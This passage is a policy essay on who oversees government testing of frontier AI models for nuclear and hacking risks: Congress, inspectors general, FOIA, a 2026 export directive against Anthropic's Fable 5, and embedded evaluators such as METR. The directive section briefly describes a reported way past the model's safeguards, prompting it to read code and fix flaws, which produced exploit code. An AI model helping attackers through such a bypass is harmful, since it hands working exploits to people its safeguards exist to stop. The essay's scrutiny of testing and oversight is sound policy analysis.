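European rules also send most of the information to regulators. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories must always assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model, which they may redact only where national security law requires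 it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

An American developer could therefore withhold a classified finding from both the AI Office and the public, though in most cases it would have little to withhold because NNSA tells companies very little. Since these rules all apply to companies, even a law requiring Anthropic to publish everything it knew about the nuclear tests would not reveal the model's answers or NNSA's grades.

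## Who oversees the testers

Congressional committees, inspectors general and the GAO have staff who can read classified documents, so secrecy alone doesn't stop them from examining a classified AI test. Everyone else has to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records but exempts nearly everything a test for nuclear risk would produce. Publicly known scrutiny has so far mostly focused on models' hacking skills, not on tests for weapons risk.

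### Committees of Congress

Members of Congress may see classified information because of their office. Their aides need clearances, which for Restricted Data usually means the Energy Department's Q clearance. The armed services committees write the yearly law that authorises NNSA's programmes, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and the science and commerce committees oversee NIST, which houses CAISI. Each committee can ask about its own agency's tests, but none is responsible for all of them. Congress had a body better suited to the job from 1946 to 1977, when a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear programme and the law required officials to keep it fully informed.

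A congressional committee depends on the agency to tell it that a test took place and what the testers found. If officials hold back, the committee can issue a subpoena or cut the agency's budget, but it first has to know what to ask for. Members who learn something alarming can't tell voters about it. If a committee has examined NNSA's tests, it would normally have done so behind closed doors, so outsiders might never hear of it.

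Lawmakers have been more vocal about AI and hacking. Besides Senator Budd's request that CAISI resume publishing, four House members asked in June 2026 for the evidence behind an order against Anthropic, and a House committee questioned a Commerce Department official about it in July. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures.

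### Inspectors general and the GAO

Each large department has an inspector general, an auditor who works inside it but reports to both Congress and the department's head. The Energy Department's auditors regularly examine weapons work. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audits Fiscal Year 2026 Work Plan* (2025) lists 17 reviews that the auditors chose themselves, including one on how Lawrence Livermore keeps track of nuclear material and one on the testing of stockpiled warheads. None concerns tests of AI models, though the auditors can add projects during the year. Since they already examine weapons work, secrecy evidently wasn't what kept AI testing off the list.

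The DOE Office of Inspector General has looked at AI mainly as something the department uses. In *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), the office called for a comprehensive framework to govern AI that reflects how the national laboratories develop and deploy it, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics* reports that, in a separate review, the office urged the department's intelligence branch to start adopting AI. That recommendation concerns the pace of adoption, not whether the department's tests of Claude are sound.

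The December 2025 report also criticizes NNSA for paying for a $90 million safety reporting system without setting measures of success or criteria for deciding whether the finished product met users' needs. The same criticism could apply to AI tests. An auditor could ask whether NNSA decided what would count as a worrying result before it questioned Claude, and how long after each model's release NNSA's testers finished. An auditor with access to the files could answer those questions without knowing how to design weapons. An auditor could also ask whether NNSA still has enough qualified people, since the Energy Department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025.

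Inspectors general can publish some information even when they must withhold a report. In May 2026 the Energy Department's auditors withheld an audit of the department's cybersecurity because it contained controlled information, and released a short document of key facts instead, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). They could do the same with an audit of AI testing.

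The Commerce Department's inspector general has jurisdiction over CAISI. The office's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (March 2026) included two projects on NIST, one about manufacturing awards and the other about semiconductor subsidies. Neither covered CAISI, though the auditors expected to add projects later in the year.

The GAO can audit almost any federal programme. Its staff can hold clearances, and it often writes a classified report along with a public version. In July 2026 GAO published a review of the ageing research facilities that NNSA uses to maintain its warheads. AI appears in it only as one of several technologies that might change the agency's priorities. GAO did that work after a Senate committee raised the subject in a report accompanying a bill, and a committee could ask for an audit of AI tests the same way. GAO also gained relevant experience in 2026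 when it tested chatbots' guardrails. The NSA would probably be harder for GAO to audit than NNSA, since intelligence agencies have long resisted its reviews.

### Freedom of information requests

Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would cover most records of a test of an AI model for nuclear risk. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, including Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. It would also cover NNSA's nuclear risk indicators if the agency controls them under the 1981 law on unclassified nuclear information.

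Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so it could cover what a developer tells the government about its model. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019. Many courts had required proof that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but now it is generally enough that the company keeps the information private and the government has promised confidentiality. A company that tests its models under a confidential agreement is well placed to meet that standard.

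The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester might therefore obtain the dates of a test, the version of the model or the number of hours testers spent on it, none of which would help anyone design a weapon. For particularly sensitive subjects, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds any records. The requester can sue, and a judge can inspect the documents in private, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security. Records of CAISI's unclassified tests are easier to obtain than NNSA's, because Exemption 1 doesn't apply to them and officials would have to rely mainly on commercial confidentiality.

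Hickok (2026) complains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Order 14409 leaves the public no way to request the government's hacking tests or their results, gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The President can't suspend the Freedom of Information Act or cancel GAO's legal powers by leaving them out of an order. But Hickok is right about the practical effect, because most requests for classified tests will fail and no official has to write a version that the public could read. The main reason for secrecy, which Hickok also gives, is that a foreign government could use published tests to work out which attacks American officials can detect.

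### The directive of 12 June 2026

No agency can order a company to submit a model for testing or to fix a problem that testers find. But the Commerce Department controls exports, and in June 2026 it used that power against two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. That day it also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

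According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. It understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and private organisations.

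Officials gave several reasons for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science advisory council, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass and that the controls were meant to get it fixed (ANI, *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

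These reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use the same bypass. The government may also have had secret intelligence that someone was already trying to do so. But officials published no evidence that the bypass gave an attacker more help than other available models did, and the case for singling out Anthropic depended on that.

Anthropic's own account became somewhat more serious over time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. It also disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned on 12 June. Anthropic said that every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Other researchers could check that claim if they had the Amazon report, but they had no evidence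 from the government to check.

An export control expert told Reuters that the order was the Commerce Department's first use of its power over emerging technologies under a 2018 law. Other experts doubted that this power applied, because people use Claude over the internet and the regulations don't treat remote access as an export. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

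The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of American organisations. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

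Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, inconveniencing ordinary programmers to guard against a danger whose size the government never publicly documented.

### What Congress learned about the order

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The questions included which technical evaluations and red team reports supported the order, who had prepared them, whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the order withdrawn. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting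 if necessary.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the order hadn't gone through a review by several agencies and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter telling one company that it needs a licence doesn't require their approval. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear laboratories, would therefore have no guaranteed say if Commerce used the same kind of letter over a model's knowledge of weapons.

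*The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler declined to confirm or deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards the order was meant to improve. The order could still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have a gap and CAISI may have reached its judgment after Lutnick acted. The evaluation itself would settle the question, or at least narrow it, and a committee could ask for it.

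Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary route in Trump's June order. That makes the testing less voluntary than it looks. But an export restriction can only keep a model from users. It doesn't give testers access to the model or show a developer what to repair, and it is of little use once someone has published the model's weights.

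Committee members from both parties were uneasy about how the bureau makes policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, objected to the bureau setting policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so the committee had some leverage.

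A similar order based on a nuclear test would be even harder to examine. Anthropic could try the Amazon technique on eight other models and publish what happened. After a nuclear test, NNSA probably couldn't show the company the answer that caused concern, so Anthropic would have nothing to compare with other models.

### Agencies that test models they use

In August 2025 NNSA was both a tester and a customer. Salem reported that it was building its nuclear filter with Anthropic, and Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that Los Alamos was using OpenAI's models for stockpile research. The NSA also both judges models' hacking abilities and uses Claude Mythos itself.

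A customer may not want to find fault with a product it depends on, especially if a bad result would delay the next version. The Energy Department's review of its dealings with Anthropic after the February 2026 order suggests that commercial disputes can also interfere with safety work.

The conflict in nuclear testing is weaker than it looks. A finding that Claude could help a stranger design a bomb would be a reason to restrict the public version, but it wouldn't stop cleared physicists from using a copy on a secret network. They might even value a model that knows more. A laboratory that runs a model every day also learns a lot about how to question it, which should make it a better tester.

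The United States has dealt with a stronger version of this conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in a 1974 law and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI is closer to the new commission's model than NNSA is, since it doesn't buy AI for secret systems. But it isn't wholly independent of the companies. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government a large allocation of computing power for testing and research, and said its technical staff would work alongside official evaluators. This help improves the tests but also makes the testers more dependent on the company they are testing.

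Trump also removed rules on agencies' own use of AI when he replaced Biden's Memorandum 25 with NSPM-11. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some government uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. NSPM-11 has no comparable framework, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

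### When one agency sets and applies the standard

Under Order 14409, the NSA director helps set the secret standard for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch mistakes. A misplaced threshold could exempt a dangerous model or burden a harmless one, and the NSA would be checking its own work. Outsiders also don't know which companies take part. The agency's deputy director wouldn't name them in August, although the NSA wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

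The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do after independent assessments in FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money.

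These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon pays for much of their work, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so an assessor that found serious faults in the NSA's standard would be criticising part of its main customer. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by paying for the assessments separately and receiving the results directly.

NNSA has the same concentration of roles. It writes the questions, marks the answers and supplies the indicators for Anthropic's filter. But the Federation's remedy would work less well here, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are themselves federally funded research centres. They would be assessing work they had probably helped to do, for the agency that pays them.

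A quicker check would be to have one weapons laboratory regrade a sample of the answers another has graded, without seeing the original grades. If the original laboratory had graded 10% of a model's answers wrongly, a second that correctly regraded 22 randomly chosen answers would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9^22). This would take a few days of work, and the answers would never leave the classified system. It wouldn't reveal a mistake that both laboratories share, such as overlooking a route to a weapon.

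CAISI could take on some of this work for biology and hacking, but it is small. UK AISI has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

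In October, METR published an early example of what this openness makes possible, a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misbehaviour posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out the danger. It also wrote that examples withheld from the public version had lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring. Readers therefore know how the withheld evidence affected METR's judgment, but they have no comparable information about NNSA's tests.

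The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't choose them or send them away, whereas METR and the others are there because the companies invited them. On nuclear weapons, METR and the others also face the same secrecy barrier as the companies.

An evaluator inside Anthropic could still help oversee the results of nuclear testing without knowing any secrets. The evaluator could find out whether the company still runs its nuclear classifier, what share of conversations it covers and who reads the ones it flags. If Anthropic were willing to share NNSA's guidance, the evaluator could also check whether the company had followed it. The public can't answer any of these questions now.

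### The case for cleared review

Defenders of classified testing reply that review by cleared specialists is normal in nuclear matters. The public doesn't inspect warhead designs, and few people think it should. Publishing even the errors in a test of an AI model's nuclear risk could teach someone about weapons.

They also argue that companies would share less if the results were public. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI its known vulnerabilities and internal reports, which it might have withheld from testers who planned to publish them. A developer can leave a voluntary programme after one embarrassing report, and the government would then know less about the next model. UK AISI publishes many of its findings and has kept most of its access, although Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

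The argument about clearances is a good reason to keep answers and grades secret, but the testing agency doesn't have to be the only judge of its own work. The Energy Department's weapons plants already have an outside reviewer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to check safety there. Its staff have clearances and can enter the plants. The board normally publishes its recommendations, and the Energy Secretary must respond publicly, but it can't order the department to change anything. A similar board for AI tests could read every transcript and still tell the public whether the tests were well designed, whether NNSA had finished them in time and whether the developer had acted on the findings.
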